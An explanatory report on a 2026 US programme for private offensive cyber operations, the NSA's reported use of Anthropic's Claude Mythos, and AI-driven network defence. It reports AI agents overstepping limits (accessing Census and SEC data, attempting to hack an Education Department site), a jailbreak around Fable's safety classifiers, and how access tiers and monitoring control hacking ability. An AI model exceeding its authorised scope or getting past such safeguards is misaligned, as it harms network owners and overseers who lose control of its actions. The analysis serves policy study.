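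Victims would normally take part indirectly. A hospital chain hit by ransomware could sign a commercial agreement with a participating company and share what it knows about the attackers. The company would then send a proposal to the National Coordination Center, which was created under a 2025 immigration order to coordinate federal task forces. Other agencies, including the Pentagon and the intelligence services, would check whether the operation conflicted with their own. The two departments' executive directors would consult each other, and the company could act only after written approval.

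Mondaq's *Presidential Memorandum Authorizes Private-Sector Offensive Cyber Operations Against Transnational Criminal Organizations* (2026) calls this a potentially "novel avenue for response" for victims. The arrangement also gives a company a commercial reason to propose operations that its clients want. Participants must disclose these agreements to the Center, so officials can at least see the conflict of interest.

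A judge approved the FBI's router cleanups, but operations under the order do not automatically need court approval. The Justice Department must review any that target an American or raise constitutional or treaty questions, and must get a court's permission where the law requires it. The law firm Steptoe argues that courts probably can't approve effective operations quickly enough and lack the technical expertise. But TrickBot, which Steptoe mentions as a precedent, is evidence against that argument, because Microsoft used a court order to disable most of TrickBot's servers in just over a week, by its own count.

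### Gangs with government connections

The companies may target any foreign group that commits cyber-enabled crime against Americans, their government or "United States interests". They may not target a group that is part of a foreign government or "wholly operated" under its direction. If the evidence is unclear, officials must assume that the group is neither. A gang that sometimes works for Russian intelligence and sometimes steals for itself is therefore a permitted target. The US Treasury said in 2023 that members of the TrickBot group were associated with Russian intelligence services, but TrickBot would still be a permitted target under this definition.

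Cooper and Chertoff think the presumption may reflect a particular interest in criminals who work as proxies for states, since those links are hard to prove. But it also means a company could enter a server that an intelligence officer uses even if everyone in Washington followed the rules, and the officer would have no reason to think the intrusion was police work.

The directors may not approve an operation that is likely to kill or seriously injure someone, or to amount to a use of force or an armed attack under international law. The White House calls these "Critical Outcomes". Cooper and Chertoff point out that the text leaves open whether anyone more senior could approve such an operation. The limit is still stricter than a ban on aggression, which resolution 3314 defines as requiring armed force. An AI that refused only aggression would therefore refuse an operation in this programme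 only if the directors had made a mistake.

### Copying keys and deleting data

Defense One (2026) reported that many contractors at a security conference in San Francisco in March 2026 backed the administration's plans but wanted to know where offence ends and defence begins. The August order instead divides operations into surveillance and effects.

A cyber surveillance operation has the "primary purpose of collecting information or intelligence", including information for later effects operations. Its operators gain access without the owner's authorisation and intend to stay undetected. It can also include "manipulation or temporary disruption" that the collection requires, provided the operators do not intend to cause physical effects or make infrastructure less usable. A cyber effects operation is activity in or through networks that "results in the manipulation, disruption, denial,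 degradation, or destruction" of information systems, the infrastructure they control or the information on them.

The White House defines surveillance mainly by its purpose and defines effects by their result, so one act can fit both definitions. Suppose a company has approval to enter a ransomware gang's server and copy the keys that unlock victims' files, and a week later an official asks it to delete the gang's data.

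| Step on the gang's server | Category |
|---|---|
| Logging in with a stolen password | Surveillance |
| Switching off an alert that would reveal the visit | Surveillance if the collection requires it, though it also manipulates the system |
| Copying the decryption keys | Surveillance |
| Finding the gang's backups so that someone can wipe them later | Surveillance |
| Deleting the data | Effects |

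The last step is clearly an effects operation, so the company would need new written approval if the first approval covered only copying. But by then the company has lawfully collected the password and the location of the backups under the surveillance approval, and deletion may take a single command.

The published rules also treat the two categories alike, so the category makes little difference to what a company can get permission to do. The same directors approve both, and the same ban on critical outcomes applies. The directors could apparently approve copying and deletion together at the start. The classified annex or the detailed procedures may set a higher bar for effects.

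The best reasons for leaving the data alone are practical and have little to do with the label. The FBI secretly entered the Hive ransomware gang's network in July 2022 and passed decryption keys to victims for about six months before the authorities seized the gang's servers. Wiping those servers in the first week would have cut off the supply of keys. A gang's server may also hold evidence, or the only readable copy of a victim's files.

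The machine may also belong to someone else, such as a hosting company in Germany with other customers on it. A private firm that finds it has exceeded its approval must stop, limit what it keeps and notify the Center. The examples given cover only Americans, systems in the United States and systems that Americans control, so the German company would have to rely on the general requirement to respect international obligations and on whatever the State Department said beforehand.

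### What the companies would risk

The order does not expressly shield companies from liability. It relies on an exemption in the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act for the "lawfully authorized investigative, protective, or intelligence activity" of a law enforcement or intelligence agency. The White House therefore insists that companies act only on the government's behalf and under its supervision. Cooper and Chertoff note that no court has directly decided whether the exemption covers private firms.

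Crowell & Moring (2026), another law firm, says the order purports to give immunity from federal prosecution. That seems to overstate the protection, since the text does not mention immunity and states that it creates no enforceable rights. The firm also warns that if the government prosecutes a hacker using evidence from one of these operations, the defence may be entitled to learn about the company's tools and staff.

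State hacking laws and civil lawsuits also remain a risk. Contractors can sometimes share the government's immunity from lawsuits, but according to Cooper and Chertoff, the Supreme Court recently held in a case involving the contractor Fluor that the immunity does not cover conduct the government had not specifically ordered or authorised. *Immunity May Not Protect Gov't-Backed Cyber Operators* (Weinstein, Podair and Saini, October 2026) raises a similar doubt. American approval also wouldn't stop a prosecutor in another country from charging the employees who carried out an intrusion there.

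AI agents make this worse for the companies. Cooper and Chertoff warn that an agent that exceeds its limits is by definition outside government supervision, so the company could lose its protection just when the agent has done something harmful. Whatever a participating company thinks about aggression, it therefore has a selfish reason to want a model that refuses to exceed the written approval.

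### Mistaken targets, retaliation and privateers

*Trump Authorizes Private Sector Participation in Offensive Cyber Operations* (Coker, 2026) reported warnings about escalation and mistaken attribution. Nick Carr, a technical director at Microsoft's threat intelligence centre and a former CISA employee, said very few organisations can reliably identify who is behind a criminal operation, and that some government agencies can't either. He acknowledged that the programme's design might reduce the problem.

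The order requires a process to confirm that each target is a criminal group, along with standard forms for identifying targets and checks by other agencies. These would probably catch careless proposals. They help less when the company is the main source of the evidence, because reviewers without the company's access would check its reasoning but not its facts.

The risk of retaliation has been addressed less fully. Crowell & Moring warns that criminals may hit back at participating companies, which have customers and offices to protect and can't hide as easily as the NSA. The order promises them no help if that happens. Companies that only share information are nervous too. Fair Observer's *Why Cyber Privateering Threatens Geopolitical Stability* quotes technology analyst Neil Shah, who expects corporate security chiefs to want assurances about how the government uses data they supplied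 for defence. If they share less, ordinary network defence will suffer.

CPO Magazine's *New White House Cyber Ops Order Appears to Authorize Digital Privateering* (2026) compares the order to privateering, in which governments licensed private ships to capture enemy vessels, but also notes the major restrictions on taking part. Most European powers gave up privateering in 1856. Privateers usually picked their own targets and kept much of what they captured, but companies acting under the August order need approval for each operation, and nothing in the order lets them keep a gang's money.

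The administration's best reply to this objection is that the order requires federal control. But under international law, a state is responsible for private parties who act on its instructions, so if a company wipes the wrong server in Brazil, the United States can't dismiss it as a rogue contractor's mistake.

The administration bases its general case on the scale of the crime, citing more than $20.8 billion in reported consumer losses in 2025, and argues for using "every available tool". The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Expands Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026) presents the programme as a way for federal law enforcement to disrupt criminals who operate from abroad. Losses of that size justify doing more, but they don't show that intrusions by companies would reduce them. The TrickBot botnet recovered within days from a disruption reportedly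 carried out by Cyber Command.

China revised its National Defense Mobilization Law sixteen days after Trump signed the order, which Fair Observer calls "a similar move". The law covers the mobilisation of civilians and civilian resources, and had not been revised since 2010. The timing is weak evidence that China was responding to the order, because its legislature normally considers a bill at several sessions over months, and the revision was probably well advanced by August. The two measures also differ in subject, since the Chinese law concerns national defence and Trump's order concerns crime.

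### No announced operation so far

CSIS's *The Presidential Memo on Combating Transnational Cybercrime* (2026) said in August that the order lacked details that would "make or break the effort". The two directors had until 11 October to produce the detailed procedures. On 15 October, *US moves to staff leaders for industry-partnered offensive cyber program* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that the government was still working to appoint the programme's leaders and had not settled how to pay companies or protect them.

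No public sign of the procedures or of a first operation had appeared by late November. The lack of an announcement doesn't prove much, because surveillance operations are supposed to stay secret. The directors must submit a status report by early February 2027, but only to two White House officials.

A different partnership with companies has moved faster. On 19 November the Justice and Homeland Security departments announced the Threat Disruption Center, which implements an executive order from March. Greig (2026) reports in *DOJ, DHS partner on new unit tackling scams and cybercrime* that companies in the centre pause victims' payments, take down fraudulent websites and ban scammers' accounts under their own terms of service, while the police seek court orders. None of this requires breaking into networks. TRM Labs, which supplies the centre's technology, said the centre had already moved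 to take down more than 1,600 scam websites. The centre is part of the Homeland Security Task Force, according to Greig. The task force's National Coordination Center is to run the August programme, so the two are easy to confuse.

Contractors may also get a larger role in military operations. The Senate Armed Services Committee advanced a provision to allow contractor cyber operations, according to a headline on the website that republished a legal note by Statham, Melendres and Caldwell (2026), *White House Memorandum Establishes Framework for Private Sector Participation*. The Pentagon's draft cyber strategy reportedly includes plans for contractors too. The terms of both matter because the August order's ban on targeting governments applies only to the Justice and Homeland Security programme, so a contractor working for Cyber Command could be inside a Chinese military network.

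### Limits an operator could check

An operator can follow some of the August limits without much judgement. Before each command, a person or an AI agent could check that a written approval exists, that it names this server and that it covers the intended action, such as deleting files rather than only copying them. If any check fails, the operator stops and reports. These checks work best if the directors list machines and permitted actions, and badly if they approve a broad goal such as "disrupt the group's infrastructure".

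Other limits depend on facts that an operator may never learn, such as who owns a server or whether a foreign government directs all of a gang's work. Under the order, officials decide most of these questions before the operation starts. A company that comes to believe people may be seriously hurt must notify the Center immediately, but the published text does not expressly require it to stop while it waits for an answer. An AI supplier could easily add that instruction, though this would mean abandoning some operations that would have been harmless.

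Agents do not always stay within their instructions. Nextgov reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's agents had accessed data from the Census Bureau and the Securities and Exchange Commission and tried to hack an Education Department website. The government would therefore also want controls outside the model, such as a network connection limited to approved servers.

The ban on critical outcomes is meant to restrain the directors themselves, and it is much harder for an agent to apply. If the gang's server also runs a clinic's appointment system, the agent would have to find that out before it could object.

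## Claude Mythos at the National Security Agency

In early 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, refused to drop two of its limits on how the Pentagon could use its products, and the Pentagon responded by trying to exclude the company from defence work. The NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, used Anthropic's most capable hacking model, Claude Mythos, despite the dispute. Court rulings and public statements document the contract dispute, but nearly everything reported about what the NSA did with Mythos comes from anonymous sources.

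### The two limits Anthropic kept

Anthropic's original contract required the Pentagon to follow the company's usage policy like any other customer, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The Pentagon Threatens Anthropic*. In January 2026 the Pentagon asked to drop that policy and use Claude for "all lawful purposes". In return, Anthropic asked for guarantees that nobody would use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons that kill without a human decision.

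The Pentagon said it wanted to do neither, but it would not give the guarantees. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, pointed out that mass surveillance of Americans is illegal, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. Defense Secretary Hegseth held that contractors such as Raytheon do not tell the state how to use what they sell it, according to the Russian technology site CNews' *Ограничения коммерческого ИИ замедлили военные разработки в США*.

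On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave them six months to phase it out. On 3 March Hegseth formally designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label the government normally reserves for firms with ties to foreign adversaries. He relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts.

The first rulings conflicted. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on 26 March and blocked one designation. In April the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, refused to suspend the other while the case continued. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* quotes the judges as weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against court interference in how the military obtains AI during a war.

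### From the agency's own systems to foreign ones

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026 and said the model was too good at finding security flaws for a public release. It gave about 40 organisations access through its Project Glasswing programme but named only 12. On 19 April, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) cited two unnamed sources who said the NSA was using the model. One said its use was spreading within the Defense Department. Anthropic and the Pentagon declined to comment, and the NSA did not respond. Four months of the phase-out period remained, so the agency was not necessarily defying the president.

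The agency reportedly began with defence. It tried Mythos on its own systems, then looked for flaws in Microsoft's, and later began exploring offensive uses, according to TechRepublic's *Anthropic’s Mythos AI Reportedly Enters NSA Offensive Cyber Planning*.

The offensive use became public in early June, when the Financial Times reported that the NSA was using Mythos "for offensive cyber operations". About half a dozen Anthropic engineers were inside the agency helping to adapt the model. Tom's Hardware's *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims* said the newspaper's sources expected Mythos to be useful for getting into networks in countries such as China or Iran, but did not know whether the engineers were assisting any active operation. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Mythos model is reportedly powering NSA offensive cyber ops* added that the Pentagon's ban on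 Anthropic did not cover the NSA's use.

It matters whether the agency was exploring offensive uses or had already broken into something. To enter a foreign network with such a model's help, operators first learn what software the target runs. The model then examines a copy of that software for flaws and writes an exploit, a program that takes advantage of one of them. Finally, somebody runs the exploit against the target. The model can do its part on a computer in Maryland without accessing anybody else's network. An AI barred only from intrusion could therefore do most of the skilled work and leave the last step to a person, unless its supplier also barred it from preparing intrusions.

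The same research can also serve defence. Mythos does the same work to find a flaw in Microsoft's software whether the NSA then tells Microsoft, which can protect every customer, or keeps the flaw secret and uses it to enter Chinese computers running that software.

On 16 August, The New York Times reported that the NSA had permission to use several versions of Mythos on an experimental basis. Antipov (2026), summarising the article for Russian readers in *Военные США думали, что избавились от Anthropic*, wrote that the agency was testing the security of American military networks and searching for potential weak points in the infrastructure of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. His headline makes the stronger claim that the NSA was secretly testing Mythos on those countries' networks. A search for weak points could involve probing live systems or studying copies of the software they use.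 No official has publicly confirmed that anyone has used Mythos to break into a foreign network.

### Why the NSA kept a banned supplier

A shortage of chips is part of the explanation. American intelligence agencies did not have enough of Nvidia's newest processors to run the latest models from OpenAI and others on their classified networks, while Mythos also ran on older ones. That supposedly made Mythos the only short-term option, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic may keep supplying Claude to the NSA*, which summarises another New York Times report. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, personally approved the arrangement. The White House also approved $9 billion for new chips, subject to congressional approval.

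The agency was also looking for other suppliers. Rudd set up a joint task force of the NSA and Cyber Command to work out how to run models from several companies on the most secret networks. The Decoder's *US Cyber Command races to deploy AI on top-secret networks* names OpenAI and Google among the companies. Lieutenant General Charles Moore, a former deputy commander of Cyber Command, said such tools were becoming essential for both offensive and defensive operations.

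A rule that let the NSA use Mythos only for spying might therefore not keep it from contributing to attacks, since Cyber Command could later attack through access the agency had gained for intelligence. There is no public evidence that this has happened with Mythos.

### The loss of Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released the model Fable 5 to the public. It uses the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which only selected partners could use, but has additional filters against dangerous requests. Three days later the administration ordered Anthropic to restrict both to American citizens. The company had 90 minutes' notice and no way to check the nationality of so many users, so it shut both models down worldwide, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic's Mythos AI reportedly cracked NSA classified systems in hours*.

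The official reason was a jailbreak, a way to get past Fable's safeguards. Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and competes with it, had reported the jailbreak to the Commerce Department. Anthropic replied that it was narrow and that other companies' public models had similar weaknesses. Alex Stamos, Facebook's former head of security, reviewed the research and agreed with Anthropic.

The order also affected the NSA. Two people familiar with the matter said parts of the agency had lost access to Mythos 5, according to Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*. One said some analysts had received notice that they would lose access, while the other thought the agency could still use earlier versions under previous arrangements. According to an unnamed official cited by a journalist at The Economist, the agency's red teams, which find weaknesses in American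 systems by attacking them with permission, lost access because their authority to use Mythos came through Project Glasswing.

The red teams may have valued the model highly. Senator Mark Warner said Rudd had told him that Mythos broke into almost all of the government's classified systems "not in weeks, but in hours". The official who spoke to The Economist said Warner had misunderstood and that the work was a controlled test of internal networks. TechSpot describes the work as an authorised exercise even on Warner's account, so it was not an intrusion.

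Less is known about what the NSA could not do without the model. Defense One reported that the change could disrupt some of the agency's work, but did not report any cancelled operations or missed attacks. The interruption may also have been short. *Anthropic Gets US Government's Permission To Redeploy Its Mythos Cybersecurity AI Model* (Moon, 2026) reported that by 27 June the government had allowed Anthropic to restore access for selected organisations. It is unclear whether these included the affected NSA analysts, and the agency may never have stopped using Mythos, but it was using several versions by August.

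The government's own order caused this loss, not the limits that Anthropic had fought over. The company was willing to supply the NSA, and there is no report that the model refused the agency's requests. The order would have had the same effect on a company that imposed no limits.

### The dispute in November 2026

Judge Lin gave her final ruling in August and found the designation before her unlawful. She held that the Pentagon had violated the First Amendment by acting on a desire "to make a public example" of Anthropic. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation, two to one.

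The appeals court's reasoning is relevant to any supplier that builds refusals into a model. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the government showed that Claude had declined to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a potential operation would violate its terms of use. The Pentagon feared that people could die if a model stopped cooperating during an operation. The judges found this fear reasonable and held that the law did not require Anthropic to have intended harm.

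Parts of the evidence look weak. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that Anthropic had since resolved the refusals, and that the government had dropped its claim that the company could manipulate its government model after delivery. The court relied instead on Anthropic's role in training the model and its theoretical ability to update the model. It is also unclear whether the refusals or the disputed operation were related to hacking. But while the ruling stands, the Pentagon can treat a model's refusals as a security risk in themselves.

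In October Anthropic asked the full court to reconsider (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The administration opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse expects the full court to take the case because the D.C. Circuit has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

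On 20 November Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, told CNBC that Anthropic was "definitely" still a supply-chain risk, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He said the Pentagon was not using Claude for "war activities". In May, however, he had called Mythos "a separate national security moment" that the whole government was dealing with. Treating Mythos as a separate matter lets the Pentagon exclude Anthropic from its supply chain while one of its agencies uses the company's model.

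The Pentagon has also been inconsistent with its contractors. Antipov reported that the Air Force told major contractors in mid-July to remove Anthropic's products from weapons and control software by 1 September, then told them a month later to wait. Steptoe expects the September ruling to encourage the department to insist on removal.

### What the limits left out

Neither of Anthropic's two guarantees mentions breaking into foreign networks, so neither would stop the NSA from entering a server in Tehran. The Decoder suggests that the company sees no conflict between its values and the NSA's work because its demands were always about protecting Americans. This explains the guarantee on surveillance better than the one on autonomous weapons, since such weapons would mostly endanger foreigners.

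Anthropic's general usage policy goes further on paper. The version it announced in 2025 prohibits using its models to compromise computers and networks but permits security work such as looking for flaws with the owner's consent. In 2024 the company announced exceptions that let selected government agencies use Claude for lawful foreign intelligence analysis but kept the bans on designing weapons and on "malicious cyber operations".

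If the Pentagon's first contract included these rules, it barred at least some hacking, and Anthropic apparently did not insist on that clause when the talks narrowed to two guarantees. The clause might have meant little in practice, because "malicious" is no easier to define than "aggression". The company and the NSA could both say that an intrusion to stop an attack on a hospital is not malicious.

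The NSA's contract reportedly has different terms. The Decoder describes a draft that bars the model from processing Americans' data and omits the "any lawful use" wording that Anthropic had rejected. The White House wanted to use the draft as a template for other companies. The full text is not public, so the contract could contain an unreported limit on cyber operations.

| Limit | Source of the limit | Effect on a foreign intrusion |
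|---|---|---|
| No mass surveillance of Americans | Anthropic's demand in the contract talks | None, if the targets are foreign |
| No weapons that kill without a human decision | Anthropic's demand in the contract talks | None, unless the intrusion controls such a weapon |
| No processing of Americans' data | Draft NSA contract, as reported | Could restrict what the model reads, but not which networks it enters |
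| No compromising of computers or networks | Anthropic's general usage policy | Would forbid it, if the policy applied to the NSA |

The clause on Americans' data could matter when an attacker works through American machines. Volt Typhoon hid behind hacked routers in American homes and offices, and an AI that followed its traffic into one of them might come across a family's emails. The clause would restrict the AI on that router but not on machines in Beijing, where the risk of a misunderstanding between governments is much greater.

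Michael gave a different list of restrictions on CNBC, where he complained that Anthropic's terms forbid "battlefield management applications" and "weapons development". He may have meant the general policy, since it restricts work on weapons. An exploit written to disable a particular air defence system could be called a weapon, but if the Financial Times is right about the embedded engineers, Anthropic did not read its rules as forbidding all offensive cyber work.

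The disputed limits therefore apparently never included a ban on foreign intrusion. There is no sign that the NSA worked under such a ban, so its experience with Mythos can't show that one fails or puts a state at any disadvantage.

### Who gets the unfiltered model

Suppliers control their models' hacking ability mainly by restricting who can use it. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the clearest example. Separate programs called classifiers check requests to Fable and send any that look dangerous to a less capable model. A member of the public who asks Fable for help breaking into a server should get a weaker answer or none, while a vetted partner can use Mythos's full ability.

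OpenAI similarly divided access when it released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The version for general customers refuses advanced cyber requests, and OpenAI said it would limit the full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers. It plans to widen access and relax some of the safeguards through its Daybreak programme. Anthropic divides its levels of access between two named products and OpenAI uses one name, but both companies decide how much help to give largely by who the customer is.

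Limiting access to vetted users works reasonably well against criminals, who would struggle to pass the vetting, but it does much less to prevent aggression by states. The NSA is about as well vetted as a customer can be, and it also breaks into more foreign networks than almost anyone else. A company that gives its least restricted model to its most trusted users will therefore give it to some of the users most likely to carry out intrusions. To bar those users from aggression, the company would need a further rule about targets and actions.

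Access controls also depend on keeping the levels apart. The June order followed a claim that a jailbreak could give Fable's public users some of the abilities meant for Mythos's partners. Anthropic disputed the extent of the jailbreak, but only the filters separate the two products.

In the spring the White House rejected Anthropic's plan to give Mythos to about 70 more companies, partly because officials feared that Anthropic lacked the computing capacity to serve them without slowing the government's own use. The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits* cites a Wall Street Journal report for this. For a time, some companies that wanted Mythos to protect their own networks had to wait while the NSA had it. Anthropic later expanded the programme to roughly 150 organisations in more than 15 countries.

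### "Unilateral disarmament"

Antipov reports that a former senior American official defended the NSA's use of Mythos in the New York Times article of 16 August, saying that giving the model up entirely would in effect be unilateral disarmament. CNews adds that the official had recently left government. Neither names the official, and both translate the remark into Russian, so the original English wording may have been slightly different.

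The official was objecting to losing the model, which was a real possibility in August. Trump's six-month phase-out was about to end, and the Air Force had just suspended its order to contractors. The remark was not about a narrower rule that would let the NSA keep Mythos but not use it to enter foreign networks. Under such a rule, the agency could still test American systems and find flaws for software makers to fix, so it would lose only part of what the official wanted to keep.

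The comparison with disarmament also holds only if Mythos has no substitute. In the spring, it had almost none on the classified networks because of the chip shortage. That became less true as the government sought more chips and Rudd's task force worked on bringing in other companies' models. OpenAI released Astra less than three weeks after the article appeared. Anthropic estimated that tools comparable to Mythos could be widely available within six to 24 months.

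Antipov reports a view in Washington that China is about six months behind in developing the most powerful models. That estimate helps the official's case, since it suggests that American restraint would not keep such tools from China for long. But six months is also little time to gain a lasting advantage from using Mythos offensively. To show that a ban on intrusion would amount to disarmament, the official would need examples of attacks that the NSA stopped by using Mythos inside foreign networks and could not have stopped otherwise, and no such examples are public.

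### Objections to the arrangement

Critics object to the arrangement for different reasons. A retired American general, writing in Fortune (2026) a few days before the NSA's use of Mythos became public, argued that "control matters" above all in military AI and objected to a supplier drawing red lines for the armed forces. The June shutdown partly supports his argument, because the NSA suddenly lost a model it did not control. But the White House caused that loss, so a contract without red lines would not have prevented it.

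Others point to a contradiction in the government's conduct. Axios noted in April that the military was expanding its use of Anthropic's tools while arguing in court that they threatened national security. Michael separates Mythos from the supply chain issue, but that resolves only part of the contradiction. If the Pentagon worries that Claude might refuse to cooperate during an operation, it should worry about Mythos too. An AI agent that stopped halfway through an intrusion could leave traces that reveal the operators.

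Seventeen former national security officials argued in a court filing on 20 October that the Pentagon had decided to punish Anthropic first and found its reasons afterwards, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. They cited the department's interest in Mythos as an example of how excluding the company could harm national security. They also warned that developers will stop building in safeguards if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes can lead to a designation. That outcome is less certain because the government is reportedly willing to sign an NSA contract without the "any lawful use" wording, and because the Pentagon accepted some safety clauses that OpenAI later added to their agreement, according to Tom's Hardware.

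Even a supplier that gets the contract limits it wants may be unable to enforce them, because it might never find out that operators had broken them. A company can normally check the requests customers send to its servers for misuse, but it presumably can't do this freely on a classified network. Anthropic's half-dozen engineers at the NSA may see some of how the agency uses Mythos, but secrecy rules would restrict what they could report to the company.

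## AI defence that never leaves the defender's own networks

An AI that refused all intrusion could still work on every machine its owner controls. The case for defending forward assumes that a state can't keep attackers out by working only on its own networks, so it depends partly on how much protection such an AI could provide. The AI could find flaws in its owner's software, patch them, watch for intruders, evict them and restore service. None of this requires entering anyone else's computer, but nearly all of it goes better with some knowledge of how attackers work.

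### Finding flaws before an attacker does

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, tested the first two tasks in its AI Cyber Challenge, which ran from 2023 to 2025. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, describe it as the largest competition so far for fully autonomous systems that find and fix software flaws. Seven teams reached the final in August 2025. The organisers had planted flaws in real open-source programs, and each team's system searched the code without human help. Systems could earn points for producing an input that triggered a flaw, which proved the flaw was real, and for writing a patch.

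DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* reports that the systems together found 54 of 70 planted flaws (77 percent) and patched 43 (61 percent). DARPA also published figures of 86 and 68 percent, which fit the same counts if the total was 63 flaws. Both sets of figures are well above those from the semifinal a year earlier, when teams found 37 percent and patched 25 percent. Each successful task cost about $152 on average.

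The systems also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. The total number of such flaws is unknown, so a success rate can be calculated only for the planted ones.

Anthropic's Project Glasswing applied a stronger model, Claude Mythos, to software in daily use. According to the programme's main page, *Project Glasswing* (2026), the launch partners include Microsoft, Google, Apple and the Linux Foundation, and Anthropic has promised participants up to $100 million in credits for using the model. Early finds included a flaw that had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and another in a line of video software that automated tests had run five million times without detecting it.

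By 22 May 2026, Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical, according to Anthropic's progress report, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one release of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two releases earlier with an older Claude model. Most of these figures come from Anthropic and its partners, but outsiders checked some of the results when Anthropic used Mythos to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. Mythos rated 6,202 flaws in those projects as high or critical, and reviewers, mostly at independent security firms, had assessed 1,752 of them. Of those, about 91 percent were real, but only 62 percent deserved the high or critical rating.

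To rate a flaw, the model must work out whether an attacker could reach it and what the attacker would gain. Mythos combined several flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the software that runs most servers, into a route from an ordinary user's account to complete control of the machine. A model that refused to analyse exploitation could still list bugs, but it would struggle to tell the owner which to fix first.

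### Patching

A patch has to fix the flaw without breaking the program, and then every user has to install it. AI already writes patches quickly. The systems in DARPA's final took 45 minutes on average. DARPA also saw signs that a system that has found a flaw can sometimes fix it where other automated methods struggle. One likely reason is that a system with a working attack can run it against the patched program to check whether it still works.

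ARPA-H, the government's health research agency, ran the challenge with DARPA. Its *Challenge showcases AI’s power to secure America’s health care* reports 11 patches for the 18 real flaws. DARPA's slides list all 11 under programs written in Java and none under C, the language of most operating systems and much industrial equipment. Power and water companies use such equipment and would want to know how well AI handles C, but only six of the real flaws were in C, too few to show how well it does in general.

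Getting patches into use takes much longer. By late May Anthropic estimated that it had reported 530 high or critical flaws to open-source maintainers, who had patched 75. Each patch took about two weeks. Many maintainers are volunteers, and some asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly. The number of patches is low partly because maintainers customarily get 90 days before a flaw becomes public, and most of that period had not yet passed. Anthropic still calls this a problem. Companies that used another Claude model on their own code patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks, which suggests that passing work between organisations causes more of the delay than writing the fix does.

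A published patch also endangers anyone who has not installed it, because attackers can compare the old and new versions of the program to find the flaw and then exploit it.

On 8 October Anthropic began the Cyber Mission, a larger effort to protect critical infrastructure and open-source software. At the launch, Anthropic (2026) said that Glasswing's partners had found many vulnerabilities "but we haven’t yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk". The company had good reason to present Glasswing as a success, which makes this admission more credible.

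The new effort includes a free scanning service for open-source projects. Johnson (2026) reported in *Anthropic rolls out program for ‘long-term commitment’ to secure critical infrastructure* that some projects had asked for everything the model found, whether or not anyone had reviewed it. The service sends them reports sooner, each with a demonstration of the flaw and suggested patches. But the reports may contain errors, so maintainers who sign up do more of the checking themselves.

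### Watching for intruders

Patching doesn't stop an intruder who logs in with a stolen password, as Volt Typhoon did, so defenders also have to watch what happens inside their networks. A large network records far more activity than people can read. The US Army collects its records in a system called Gabriel Nimbus and has added AI tools to it that flag likely threats and answer questions in ordinary language. *Speed as a Weapon* (Garrett, 2026) quotes an Army captain as saying that this "empowers one analyst to act as many". Garrett is a soldier writing for Army Cyber Command, and his article gives no figures for intruders found or false alarms raised.

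The Army is also building the AI agents that Lieutenant General Eubank, the head of Army Cyber Command, described in October. Task Force Lexington, which builds them, started with a few jobs, including exploitation analyst, a role that involves penetrating target networks, according to the Pentagon's job descriptions. The task force has since planned a Cyber Protection Team made up entirely of agents, according to *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (Lawrence, 2026). Such teams normally consist of people who search military networks for intruders and help remove them.

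The agents first practise in a sandbox, an isolated test environment. People check their work and retrain them, then gradually let them operate on the Army's real network. Eubank said that none "have strayed to this point" and that his staff were working out how to reduce the guardrails over time. Lawrence's account of his remarks includes no measure of how often the agents catch an intruder. In a separate project called Griffin, the Army wants to buy a set of defensive agents. The Army received more than 100 proposals and planned to name two winners in mid-October.

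An AI that watches a network needs to know a lot about how attacks work. An intruder may use only ordinary Windows commands, as Volt Typhoon did, so the AI has to recognise a suspicious sequence of them, such as copying the password database and then deleting the record of it. Detecting fraud takes similar knowledge. At a bank taking part in Glasswing, Mythos helped stop a $1.5 million transfer after a criminal took over a customer's email account and made fake phone calls.

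### Evicting intruders and restoring service

Defenders evicting an intruder try to find every way the intruder could get back in before they close any, because an intruder who sees one stolen account stop working may switch to another or start destroying data. If the intruder has copied the password database, everyone needs a new password, and so do the programs that log in to other systems automatically. An AI agent could list the affected accounts, compare each machine with a clean copy and suggest the order of work. It would have to know the methods intruders use to return, such as a scheduled task that reinstalls their software.

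Restoring service depends more on knowing the organisation. The defenders need backups from before the break-in and a record of which systems rely on which others. They also have to confirm that they have closed off the way the intruder first got in, or the intruder can use it again to enter the restored system. Suppliers already offer AI for this stage. Johnson reports that Anthropic has offered models and technical support, including for incident response, to more than half of the American states and to large infrastructure operators.

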